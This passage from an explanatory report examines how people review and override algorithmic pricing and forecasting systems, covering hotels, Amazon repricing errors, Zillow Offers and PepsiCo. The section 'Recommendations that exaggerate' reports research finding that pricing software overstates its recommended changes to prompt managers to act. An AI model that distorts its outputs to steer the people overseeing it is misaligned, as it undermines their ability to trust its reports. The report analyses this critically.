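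A reviewer's override can also make itself look correct. If a demand planner distrusts a forecast of 140 coats and orders only 100, and the shops sell all 100, her figure looks exactly right even if customers would have bought more. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* when they discuss whether a forecast has harmed anyone. On one view of harm, the answer depends on what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast, which company records rarely show.

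### A supervisor who may never find out

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show mathematically that even unlimited experience may not settle whether a machine is better than its supervisor. In their model, a machine gives advice on a long series of similar decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor has her own opinion on each case and makes the final decision. She is unsure whether the machine is better than she is, and she updates her belief as results come in.

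Two assumptions cause the problem. First, because the stakes are high, the doctor always does what seems best for the current patient and never tries the other option just to learn from it. Second, she finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts. A biopsy shows whether the patient has the disease, but she gets no result if she sends the patient home. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

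De Véricourt and Gurkan write the reviewer's belief that the machine is better than she is as a probability, b, and follow its log odds, log(b/(1 − b)), over time. If the log odds grow without limit in either direction, she becomes certain. They prove that under some conditions she never becomes certain and keeps following the machine in some cases and overruling it in others. She may also become convinced that the machine is better when it is worse.

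A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have the disease. The machine correctly diagnoses 80 per cent of both sick and healthy patients, the doctor correctly diagnoses 70 per cent of each, and their errors are independent. The doctor judges the machine by counting how often each was right when they disagreed, but she can count only the patients she sent for a biopsy.

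| When they disagree | Machine right | Doctor right | She does a biopsy if she trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects disease, machine does not | 168 | 42 | Herself |
| Machine suspects disease, doctor does not | 72 | 98 | The machine |
| All disagreements | 240 | 140 | |

If the doctor trusts herself, she finds from her biopsies that the machine was right four times out of five, so she starts to trust the machine. She then biopsies the patients in the second row and finds that she was right more often than the machine, so she goes back to trusting herself. Her trust keeps switching because she checks only the suspicions of whichever one she trusts, and those are usually wrong because most patients are healthy. She never sees the complete count, which would favour the machine by 240 to 140.

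When the disease is common, the doctor can keep trusting the machine even though she is more accurate. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and the machine is right 70 per cent of the time and the doctor 80 per cent. If she starts out trusting the machine, she will biopsy the disputed patients only when it says they have the disease. Those biopsies will show that the machine was right 98 times and she was right 72 times, so she will have no reason to change her mind.

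A doctor who knew how common the disease was could correct her count, so real supervisors might do better than the model suggests. The model proves what can happen under its assumptions but doesn't measure how often it happens. Still, it gives a reason to be careful about diagnosing algorithm aversion. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out that people who systematically override a machine may work in conditions that prevent them from learning how good it is.

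A hotel manager gets even less information than the doctor, who learns from a biopsy which opinion was right. But a hotel can charge the software's price on a few randomly chosen Saturdays without hurting anyone, so the assumption that the supervisor never experiments fits pricing less well than medicine.

### When overrides become training data

The software has a similar problem, because it learns from prices that the manager has changed. Suppose it estimates demand from two November Saturdays. On one, the trade fair took place, the hotel charged €140, and 28 guests booked. On the other, the manager knew that the fair was off and cut the price to €110, and 22 guests booked. The software has no data on the cancellation, so a straight line through these two points would show bookings rising by one for each extra €5 on the price, when they actually fall by one. The software would then recommend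 the highest price that its guardrails allowed.

The manager was right to override the software, but her override led it to a wrong estimate. Real software uses data from far more than two Saturdays, so a single override would distort its estimates much less. But a manager who regularly cuts prices on quiet nights will push the estimates in the same direction year after year. If she recorded the reason for each cut, the software could compare the weekend of the cancelled fair with other weekends without a fair.

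Some overrides improve the software's training data. If the hotel has always charged €140 on fair weekends, the software has booking data for only one price. Suppose the manager tries €150 on a whim, and 26 guests book. The hotel loses €20 in revenue, but the two results give the correct effect of price on demand. The result of the whim is better training data than that of the well-informed cut because the manager's choice had nothing to do with how many people wanted a room.

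Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang have developed a framework for how reviewer and algorithm influence each other. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary by CRA, the consulting firm where Cohen works, reports that a manager's overrides affect both today's price and the demand signals from which the algorithm learns. Manager and algorithm together can outperform either alone, but only if the manager's judgment differs enough from the algorithm's to teach it something and isn't biased enough to cancel out the benefit. Early overrides are valuable mainly because the algorithm learns from them, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors.

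The €150 experiment illustrates the point about timing because it gives the software a lot of information when it has data on only one price, and almost none once it has data on 20. After that, an override is worthwhile only if it sets a better price. These findings come from analysis, and CRA reports no trial in a working business, so they describe when overrides can help without showing that managers' overrides usually do.

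### A host who approves every price

In *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, Miroshnichenko (2026) claims that human approval makes old pricing records more useful to a new algorithm. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, a program that tries different prices in different circumstances and shifts towards those that earn the most. It recommends a price for each night, and the property's host accepts it or sets another.

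Such a program learns slowly because a small property gets few bookings. Miroshnichenko estimates that it needs more than 200 booked nights, which would take two to three years. It could learn faster by starting with old records, but an earlier pricing system chose the prices in them. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to past nights with prices that the new program would have been likely to choose. Miroshnichenko argues that no correction is necessary if the same host approved prices under both systems, because the prices that took effect would then follow the same pattern.

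That can't be true in general. Suppose the host accepts 80 per cent of recommendations and otherwise charges €130. If the old system recommended €120 and the new one recommends €140, most nights are priced at €120 in the old records and €140 in the new ones. According to the paper's own appendix, when the host accepts any recommendations, the patterns match only if both systems recommend the same prices, which "need not hold in general". Miroshnichenko takes the p-value of 0.000 from a statistical comparison of the two patterns as a strong match, but a value that low is evidence that they differ.

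The next claim in the appendix is that old records are a valid starting point if both systems choose from the same set of prices and the host's habits don't change. This narrower claim is more reasonable, but those conditions aren't enough if the host acts on private information. A host who cuts the price because a festival has moved elsewhere creates the same kind of misleading record as the hotel manager who knew about the trade fair.

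Miroshnichenko recognises that overrides can mislead the program and tries to reduce their influence by giving the overridden nights a weight of −0.5. However, a negative weight gives the program a better score for fitting those nights badly. A small positive weight would reduce their influence without this problem.

The tests used four years of records from one property with two rooms, but a computer model simulated how guests responded to prices. Starting with old records rather than with no data reduced the revenue lost through poor price choices by 11.7 per cent over the first 50 nights and 6.4 per cent over the first 200. Almost all the saving came in the first 100 nights. Importance sampling did worse than starting with no data.

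Miroshnichenko acknowledges that the simulated guests were based on the same records that gave the program its head start, which could make the method look better than it is. No host or guest took part in a live test. The simulation plausibly suggests that old records can help, but the proof doesn't establish that human approval is the reason.

### Recommendations that exaggerate

A company that sells pricing software can also adapt to its customers' habits. Garcia and colleagues argue that this happened in the nine hotels they studied, where managers changed prices so rarely that the company had a reason to make its software overstate how much a price should change.

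The data cover about 14 months and include about 60,000 bookings and almost six million daily observations of recommended and actual prices. The main analysis uses two million observations in which the manager had previously copied the recommendation, so any later gap between the two prices came from new information or inaction, not from an earlier disagreement.

The chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1 per cent if the recommendation had not changed since the last update, and above 11 per cent if it had moved by more than 10 per cent. Managers who changed a price after such a move copied the recommendation 95 per cent of the time, more often than after small moves. When they typed in their own price instead, they changed it by only about 0.72 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the recommendation.

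Managers accepted the boldest recommendations most readily, yet when they set their own prices, they moved only part of the way toward the price the software recommended. Garcia and colleagues explain both patterns with a model in which the best price depends on three pieces of information. The software has the first. The second comes to the manager's mind as soon as she thinks about the price, for example that the hotel's chef is on leave. She can discover the third only by working out the price properly.

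A reviewer can leave the old price without thinking about it, copy the recommendation with a little effort, or work out her own price, which takes more effort. On a busy day, only a large change in the recommendation will get her attention, and she will then probably accept it because she has no time to work out her own price.

The software company advertises its customers' revenue gains, so it wants its hotels to earn more, but the manager is the one who spends time changing prices. The company would therefore like her to change them more often than she finds worthwhile. It can get her attention by exaggerating the changes it recommends. Garcia and colleagues estimate that recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as the software's information justified. Their estimates for individual hotels imply figures from about 1.1 to 1.7.

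Suppose the data in the invented hotel's software suggest that the best price has risen from €120 to €130, but the software recommends €132. If the manager accepts €132, the hotel loses only €0.80 compared with the best price, whereas staying at €120 would lose it €20. A slight exaggeration therefore loses the hotel little money if it prompts her to act.

But the manager knows that the software exaggerates, and she adjusts for this. If the company switched to honest recommendations without her knowing, she would take €130 to mean about €128 and be less likely to act, so the company has no reason to stop exaggerating. Both lose when she copies a price that overshoots, because the hotel earns less and the company has a smaller gain to advertise.

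### What full delegation might be worth

Garcia and colleagues used the model to estimate what would happen if the software set every price itself and exaggeration served no purpose. They compared this with the current arrangement and with never changing prices. The table shows four of the nine hotels.

| Hotel | Mispricing loss avoided by managers using recommendations | Mispricing loss avoided by full delegation |
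|---|---|---|
| A, a resort hotel | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| I, the only city hotel | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| C, a resort hotel | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| G, a resort hotel | 3.2% | 35.7% |

The percentages refer to the money that hotels lose through wrong prices, so a 36 per cent reduction does not mean 36 per cent more profit. About 80 per cent of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often, about 10 per cent from honest recommendations, and the remaining 10 per cent from processing the information without effort.

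Even at hotel G, almost two thirds of the loss would remain after delegation, because the software lacks the manager's information. The researchers say the software has less than 20 per cent of the information relevant to the best price, although their pooled estimates imply about 31 per cent. On either figure, the managers could know more than the software but rarely make the effort to use what they know. In the model, delegation would be a mistake for a hotel whose manager has good information and can change prices easily.

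No hotel tried full delegation, so these gains are estimates from a model fitted to real records. The researchers also had to infer the exaggeration from how managers responded, because they had no access to the pricing algorithm and could not observe the best price. But a manager who averaged her own figure with the software's, as people did in the experiments by Balakrishnan and her colleagues, would follow a recommendation only part of the way even if it was not exaggerated.

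In the model, inactivity also counts as evidence that changing prices takes effort, but managers might have kept prices steady to avoid annoying guests. Garcia and colleagues reply that guests can't tell whether a manager copied a price or worked it out herself, yet the estimated cost of working out a price is about ten times the cost of giving it some attention. Guest annoyance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the delay, but this doesn't rule out other reasons, such as distrust of the software.

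The comparison leaves out a compromise in which the software's price takes effect by default but the manager can override it. This might keep most of the gain from frequent updates while still letting the manager act on an email about a cancelled fair. Garcia and colleagues suggest that hotels avoid full delegation partly because people have little tolerance for machine errors. The software company may also prefer to leave the final decision, and the blame for a bad price, with the manager.

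### Losing skill through lack of practice

If the software sets most prices, the manager gets less practice at setting them. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, made the classic argument about this problem. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people who no longer do the job by hand gradually lose the skill they need to take over. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which is hard to form in a few seconds when they have not been running it.

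The better an algorithm works, the more its reviewers' skills decline, because they have fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first people to supervise a new system rely on skills they gained before it arrived, and that their successors won't have those skills. A hotel manager who set prices by hand for ten years might know roughly how many bookings a trade fair brings, while someone who has only ever clicked "accept" might not.

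A manager who has lost the skill of pricing, or never learned it, could study a price carefully and still not know what to charge, whereas a complacent manager could spot a wrong price if she looked.

The best-known recent field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. Doctors there still performed some examinations without the system, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before it was introduced.

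Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is striking because all 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI. Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. A change in workload or patients could explain this, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

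Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to the highlighting and looked less carefully without it, which could pass after a few weeks of unassisted work. The study can't show which explanation is right because it didn't follow doctors after they went back to working alone.

There appears to be no comparable study of demand planners or pricing managers. The larger losses among inexperienced managers in the pharmacy experiment suggest that practice matters, but the experiment didn't test whether managers' skill declined after they used software.

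Company records can't easily fill the gap, because a planner's overrides add less value both when she loses skill and when the software improves. To detect a loss of skill, a company would need forecasts she made without seeing the software's, both before the software arrived and several years later. Few companies collect these, and Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest that outside researchers find forecasting hard to study because so much of it is done in private.

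## Choosing what people review and helping them judge it

When software sets thousands of prices, a company has to decide which ones people will review. The experiment in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* draws on Walmart data covering 3,049 products in ten stores, which makes 30,490 prices if each store has its own. Four people who each spend 40 hours a week reviewing them would have about 19 seconds per price if prices changed weekly, and less than 3 seconds if they changed daily.

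In 19 seconds, a reviewer can notice that a price looks odd, but she can't search her email for news of a cancelled trade fair. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the four reviewers can make 960 checks a week, enough for about 3 per cent of the prices.

### Sending the riskiest cases to a person

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 recommendations were badly wrong, and the reviewer corrected half of the bad ones she saw and needlessly changed 5 per cent of the good ones. Suppose the company now gives each recommendation a risk score and sends her only the 100 riskiest, of which 16 are wrong. The amounts in the table are again based on a saving of €180 per correction, a cost of €5 per needless change and €4 of her time per check.

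| | She reviews all 1,000 | She reviews the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 10 | 8 |
| Needless changes | 49 | 4 |
| Bad recommendations that take effect | 10 | 12 |
| Gain before the cost of her time | €1,555 | €1,420 |
| Cost of her time | €4,000 | €400 |

With sorting, she makes two fewer repairs but 45 fewer needless changes. For review to be worthwhile, an average repair now has to gain only about half as much as a needless change loses, instead of 4.9 times as much. She could also use some of the time she saves to examine cases more carefully. If she caught 75 per cent of the bad cases she reviews instead of 50, she would make 12 repairs, more than when she reviewed everything.

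She might also become more suspicious and assume that a price must be wrong because the software flagged it. If she changed 20 per cent of the good prices instead of 5 per cent, she would make 17 needless changes.

The four bad recommendations she no longer sees will tend to be the ones that only a person could have caught. A risk score can pick out large price changes, products with little sales history and forecasts with a wide margin of error, but €140 for a Saturday in November is none of these. The email about the fair can't raise the score, because the software has no access to it. Reviewers therefore need a way to open any price they have heard something about, whether or not the software flagged it.

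The company can also check a random sample of unflagged prices, but only to estimate how many are wrong. With four bad prices among 900, a reviewer who checks 50 a week would come across one every four or five weeks on average. If she checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

A company may be able to choose forecasts for review simply by checking where its tool has done worse than a basic method. Prophet, the forecasting tool in the Walmart experiment, supports a routine that flags such forecasts. People in the experiment improved forecasts on average only for products on which Prophet was less accurate than exponential smoothing, and they made forecasts much worse only where Prophet was clearly better. This evidence covers only ten food products. A company would also have to rely on past forecasts, which may not show where the tool will do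 badly next month.

### Limits for prices that nobody checks

Most prices will still take effect without human review, and a company relies on guardrails for those. Two failures on Amazon show what can happen without guardrails.

In April 2011, two booksellers were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports the biologist Michael Eisen's explanation. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. The second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times that new price. Together, the two steps raised both prices by almost 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a price of $135 would take about 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, the first seller's price fell to $106.23, and the second seller's then fell too.

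Neither program was faulty in the usual sense. One priced just below its rival and the other charged a premium, and the percentage gap between them was the same at $100 as at $20 million. A fixed ceiling at either shop would have stopped both prices from climbing. If the undercutting seller had refused to go above $200, the other would have settled at about $254. A limit on how fast prices could rise would have helped less, because a price rising 20 per cent a week still goes from $135 to about $480 in seven weeks.

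The opposite failure happened on 12 December 2014, when a repricing tool called RepricerExpress cut the prices of many British sellers' goods on Amazon to as little as one penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that it happened between 7pm and 8pm. One video-games retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. PYMNTS's *UK Amazon Glitch Prices Thousands Of Items At One Penny* reports that another seller learned of the problem from a competitor's phone call and had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. Amazon cancelled the vast majority of orders for the affected goods.

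Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a loop in which the software kept lowering prices, but Channel 4 News found that the cause was still unclear three days later. Repairing the damage took longer than the error lasted. ChannelX (2014) says RepricerExpress had a fix by 8pm but was still restoring the original prices after 11pm.

A bookseller who checked prices once a week would have caught the textbook's price spiral long before it reached a million dollars. Nobody could have reviewed the penny prices in time, because 1,600 orders came in within an hour, or one every 2.25 seconds. Fast errors need an automatic limit, such as a minimum price that covers the cost of the goods. Keeping that limit outside the repricing program would be safer, because a fault that produces a one-penny price could also disable the program's own minimum.

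Guardrails of this kind stop absurd prices, but they don't catch €140 on the weekend of the cancelled fair, because that is a normal price for the hotel. Guardrails tight enough to block it would also block good prices, as may have happened to some of Zalando's discounts.

### What went wrong at Zillow

Zillow, the US property company, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on prices that were a few per cent too high. Its Zillow Offers programme bought homes and resold them. This required forecasting house prices three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter that WRAL TechWire quotes.

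In the third quarter of 2021, the programme bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow reduced the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get (Zillow Group, 2021). It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the following quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy (Zillow Group, 2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the operation lost more than $380 million in total in the third quarter. Zillow closed the programme and cut a quarter of its workforce.

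Zillow did have a limit on results, aiming to keep its result per home within two percentage points of its target. But Fox Business' *Zillow stock craters on plans to exit house-flipping business* reports that the company expected to sell its backlog, and the homes it had agreed to buy, for 5 to 7 per cent less than it was paying. A limit on results can't stop a bad purchase, because the result is only known months later. A limit on the number of homes bought in a week, or on the total at risk if prices stopped rising, would have applied before Zillow bought the homes.

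Chief executive Rich Barton blamed Zillow's losses on the unpredictability of house prices. Zillow also said that labour and supply shortages had left it with a backlog, so it held homes for longer than planned. Ali Wolf, an economist at the research firm Zonda, said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) that the pandemic had broken forecasters' models in general. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company also argued that the business needed too much capital to become consistently profitable. The Philadelphia Inquirer concluded that Zillow had misread the market and overpaid.

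None of these accounts establishes how much authority Zillow's pricing staff had to change an offer, so it's unclear what share of the $304 million came from weak review. Estimating that share would require records of the offers staff could change, the changes they made and the price at which each home later sold.

Zillow's average shortfall of 5 to 7 per cent must have had a cause common to many homes, and the obvious candidate is a wrong assumption about where the whole market was heading. If Zillow's estimate for each home had typically been 10 per cent off but the errors had been unrelated, they would have almost cancelled out over 9,680 homes, leaving an average error of about 0.1 per cent.

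Another possibility is that owners accepted the offers that were too generous and turned down the rest. If the company offers one owner 10 per cent too much and another 10 per cent too little, and only the first sells, it overpays by 10 per cent even though its estimates were right on average.

Zillow had enough employees to look at every home it bought. Two hours on each purchase would have taken about 37 full-time employees, and the company had several thousand. A visit might catch some of the overgenerous offers by revealing problems missing from the software's data, such as a damp basement, but it wouldn't reveal that prices across the country were about to rise more slowly. Somebody also has to review the market forecast, a single assumption that affects every offer and probably deserves more attention than any one house.

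### Making people think first

After a case reaches a reviewer, the company can still influence how she judges it. One way is to use a cognitive forcing function, a screen feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these in an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with suggestions from an AI. One asked for the participant's own answer first, another made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request.

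These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more than others, so the designs may be less helpful for a company's least attentive reviewers.

Making their own estimate first protects people against anchoring but also makes them less likely to follow good advice. The salespeople at the US metals company, who entered their own prices first, ignored most of the model's recommendations. It therefore makes sense to ask for a first estimate only on the 100 flagged recommendations, not on all 1,000. The software is right in 84 of those 100 cases, so even there a first estimate can lead people to reject good advice.

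### Training and accountability

Companies can also let people experience the software's failures before they depend on it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. This reduced but didn't remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

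The same training could backfire if it caused the aversion that Dietvorst's group found in people who had seen an algorithm's mistakes. A hotel could reduce this risk by showing new managers the kinds of errors the software makes and its overall record. For example, learning that the software has no information about cancelled events would teach managers when to doubt it, whereas seeing a few absurd prices would only show them that it can be wrong.

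The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a flight simulation made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in the personnel-selection experiment from Romeo and Conti's review, stressing people's responsibility made no significant difference. Perhaps people check more when they expect to have to justify particular decisions, and a general reminder of responsibility has little effect.

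If a manager has to explain every override but never an acceptance, her safest course is to accept everything. But *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites a 2000 experiment by Goodwin in which asking forecasters to explicitly request a change, or to give a reason for it, reduced harmful changes while preserving useful ones. Goodwin's group later found that screens that restricted changes too tightly could lead to larger and more harmful ones.

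### When explanations and uncertainty help

Explanations are the most popular remedy but one of the least reliable. Romeo and Conti conclude that they often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in their used-car experiment.

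An explanation normally gives only the reasons for a recommendation, so a reviewer with no other evidence has little basis for rejecting it. Explanations should be more useful to reviewers who can check them. If the hotel's screen showed that the €140 price was based on the assumption of a trade fair that weekend, a manager who had read the email would see at once that the assumption was false. That detail would help her more than a chart of everything that had influenced the price.

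Showing a forecast's uncertainty has a similar limitation. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them trust it more when it deserved more trust, but this alone didn't improve their final decisions. For that, they also needed to know something the AI didn't. For the invented hotel, a screen might show a forecast of 28 bookings with a likely range of 22 to 34. The true figure without the fair is 16, which is outside the range because the range reflects ordinary variation between Saturdays, not events the software has no data on.

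### Letting people adjust the parts of a forecast

Planners who can see how the software builds a forecast might correct only the part they know about. Leif Feddersen's *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* tested this with about 230 online participants, screened for having or wanting a job in sales or management. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three food products.

Some participants saw only the forecast, others also saw its components, and another group could redraw the components. For Memorial Day in 2016, for example, Prophet started from a general sales level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, which gives about 70. In the table, an error of 1.00 means participants did exactly as well as the unchanged forecast.

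| What participants could do | Forecasts they changed | Average error relative to Prophet | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| See the components | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| See and adjust the components | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 |

Participants who could adjust the components had the highest average error, but the differences between the averages could easily be due to chance. Their performance also varied the most, and this result is clearer. They changed fewer forecasts, yet made four of the five largest changes. Dragging a line for Mondays or for the general level changes the forecasts for several days at once, so a small slip can cause large errors. They were also the least satisfied group and felt they understood the model least, although they had seen as much of it as any other group.

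The experiment's design put human judgment at a disadvantage. Participants had no private information, so most of their changes were bound to make the forecasts worse, yet they earned a bonus for improving a forecast and lost nothing for worsening it. Experienced planners with news about a promotion might adjust the components well. Until someone tests that, showing planners the components but letting them change only the final number looks safer.

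### Showing what an override would do

PepsiCo's PricingAI recommends everyday prices for more than 40 product groups in the United States and Mexico. Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues (2026), in *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale*, describe a feature that lets a planner change one price and immediately see the predicted effect on volume, revenue and margin across the whole range, including sales that would move to or from competing products. Planners can also set limits, such as on margins or the price gap between pack sizes, and ask for a new recommendation.

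This could stop planners from judging a price only by that product's sales. A planner who cuts the price of a large bag of crisps would see how many buyers she was taking from the small bag. But the figures come from the same model as the recommendation, and they will be wrong if the model lacks information the planner has. In the invented hotel, a manager who tried €110 instead of €140 would see a predicted loss of €620, because the software's forecast still has the fair filling the hotel. The cut would actually gain €180. The predicted loss would have led her to reject a good override, unless the screen also let her enter the fair's cancellation.

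Everyone who wrote the paper works for PepsiCo, and its claims of success are the company's own. They report that in most markets the business accepted about 85 per cent of recommendations from PromoAI, a separate tool that plans promotions. That figure measures how often people followed the recommendations, not whether they were right to. The company's senior management confirmed the gains in revenue and margin, but the paper gives no amounts. The improvements of 2 to 5 per cent it mentions are an industry benchmark for pricing tools in general. PricingAI estimates how uncertain its figures are, but uses only the average estimate when it looks for the best prices, to keep the calculation manageable.

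### Software that declines to recommend

A system can also hold back a recommendation when the evidence for it is weak. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (Cadahia Delgado, 2026) proposes this for manufacturers that sell through independent shops. Before recommending a new list price, the software runs a series of checks, including one on whether past prices varied enough to show how customers respond. If a check fails, the price stays the same and the software gives the reason. The company may then need to run a price experiment, wait for more data, or correct a flaw in the analysis.

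The paper's most useful result is a rule for when changing a price is better than keeping it. Suppose profit falls with the square of the pricing error, as it does in the invented hotel. If the current price is €120 and the software recommends €140, the increase raises profit as long as the best price is above €130. If the best price is only €128, keeping €120 loses €12.80 compared with charging the best price, and moving to €140 loses €28.80. Across many recommendations, following the software raises profit if the best prices are, on average, more than halfway from the current prices to the recommended ones. A recommendation can therefore be quite inaccurate and still be worth following.

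A company can't observe the best price, so Cadahia Delgado tested the system mainly on simulated markets. The table shows losses as a share of contribution, which is revenue minus variable costs. A price change is harmful if it leaves profit lower than the old price would have.

| | Always follow the software | Follow it only when the checks pass | Never change the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First market: contribution lost | 5.2% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
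| First market: harmful changes | 9.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Second market: contribution lost | 2.7% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Second market: harmful changes | 35.7% | 3.6% | 0% |

The checks prevented nearly all harmful changes but also blocked many profitable ones. They rejected 52 per cent of cases with usable data in the first market and 87 per cent in the second. In the second market, a rule that made changes equally often but at random would have made harmful ones in 5.0 per cent of cases, so the system avoided harm mostly by rarely making changes. Waiting helped in a variant of the first market where customers were much more sensitive to price. The system lost 8.7 per cent there, compared with 12.7 per cent from always following the software.

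In the second market, the system acted slightly more often when the data were unusable than when they were usable. It failed worst where past prices had responded to the previous week's demand, as they would if a hotel manager cut prices after every quiet week. Prices set this way vary a lot, but the variation is misleading.

Guardrails also affected the results. In the first market, the software could only choose prices within 10 per cent of a competitor's, and the best price was often at or above the upper limit. In those cases, any increase was an improvement, so the software only had to get the direction right. This condition favours always acting, and it may not hold in a real market.

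The paper includes two checks on real records from a US supermarket chain. In the first, two estimates for the same product from successive periods should have agreed within their stated margins of error 95 per cent of the time, but they typically did so only 56.5 or 76.2 per cent of the time, depending on the method. In the second, which covered 10,676 price changes, the estimates predicted customers' responses worse than assuming no response. Cadahia Delgado reports passing only ten of the 30 tests set in advance. No company has tried the system. Letting software abstain is still reasonable, but the threshold is difficult to set, and keeping a hotel's price at €120 is also a pricing decision.

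### Measuring whether review works

A company needs a record of each recommendation to find out whether its reviewers help. The record should include the original output, the data the software had at the time, whether a person opened the case, the final price and the reason for any override. Reviewers have to give the reason before the result is known, or they will be tempted to fit it to the outcome. Reasons chosen from a short list, such as "event cancelled" or "competitor changed price", are easier to analyse than free text, but the list should include a space for anything else.

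For forecasts, this record is usually enough to calculate forecast value added. For prices, a company also needs an experiment like Zalando's, which blocked overrides for about two weeks. The company could run a small experiment continuously by letting most overrides take effect and blocking some at random.

Suppose a hotel chain's managers make 1,000 overrides a month, each for a single night, and the chain withholds 200 of them. If revenue per night has a standard deviation of €600, the chain would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of about €133 per override after one month. Withholding 500 would lower the detectable effect to about €106, so the chain can learn nearly as much by blocking a fifth of the overrides as by blocking half. Comparing overrides by reason takes longer. If only 100 a month concern cancelled events, the chain needs about ten months to measure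 their effect equally well.

The chain should define in advance which overrides are exempt, such as corrections of obvious errors. If managers could exempt any override they felt strongly about, the test would cover only the ones they doubted. The chain should also assign neighbouring nights or similar rooms to the same group, because guests who find one price too high may book another night or room. Because chance decides which overrides are withheld, the software can also learn from the results without confusing the effects of high prices with those of high demand.

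This test can't detect bad prices that managers accepted, because there is no override to withhold. To estimate how often managers miss bad prices, the company could add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the review list, keep them from reaching customers, and count how many the reviewer catches. A single round gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a manager catches ten out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

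## Whether human control protects competition and consumers

An override can hurt a hotel and help its guests. Suppose the trade fair goes ahead and the software correctly recommends €140, but the manager thinks this is too much to charge her regular guests and keeps the price at €120. Her decision costs the hotel €320 and appears as a mistake in its records, but guests gain between about €440 and €590 in total, depending on which of the 32 people who want a room at €120 get the 30 available.

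In an experiment like Zalando's, her override would count as unprofitable, and a company that acted on the results would block the next override like it. Forecast value added and profit experiments cover the first two tests of success, accuracy and profit, but not the protection of consumers and competition, so a manager who does well on her employer's measures may do nothing for the public.

A high price on a busy weekend isn't in itself a competition problem. Hotels normally keep each other's prices down because guests can choose the one across the street. Guests lose that protection if software steers two neighbouring hotels to a higher price than they would charge as rivals. A manager who cuts her price restores some of it, and she might fill her hotel for a weekend. But if the neighbour matches her price, both hotels earn less than before, and her records look bad again.

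### How RealPage's software arrived at a rent

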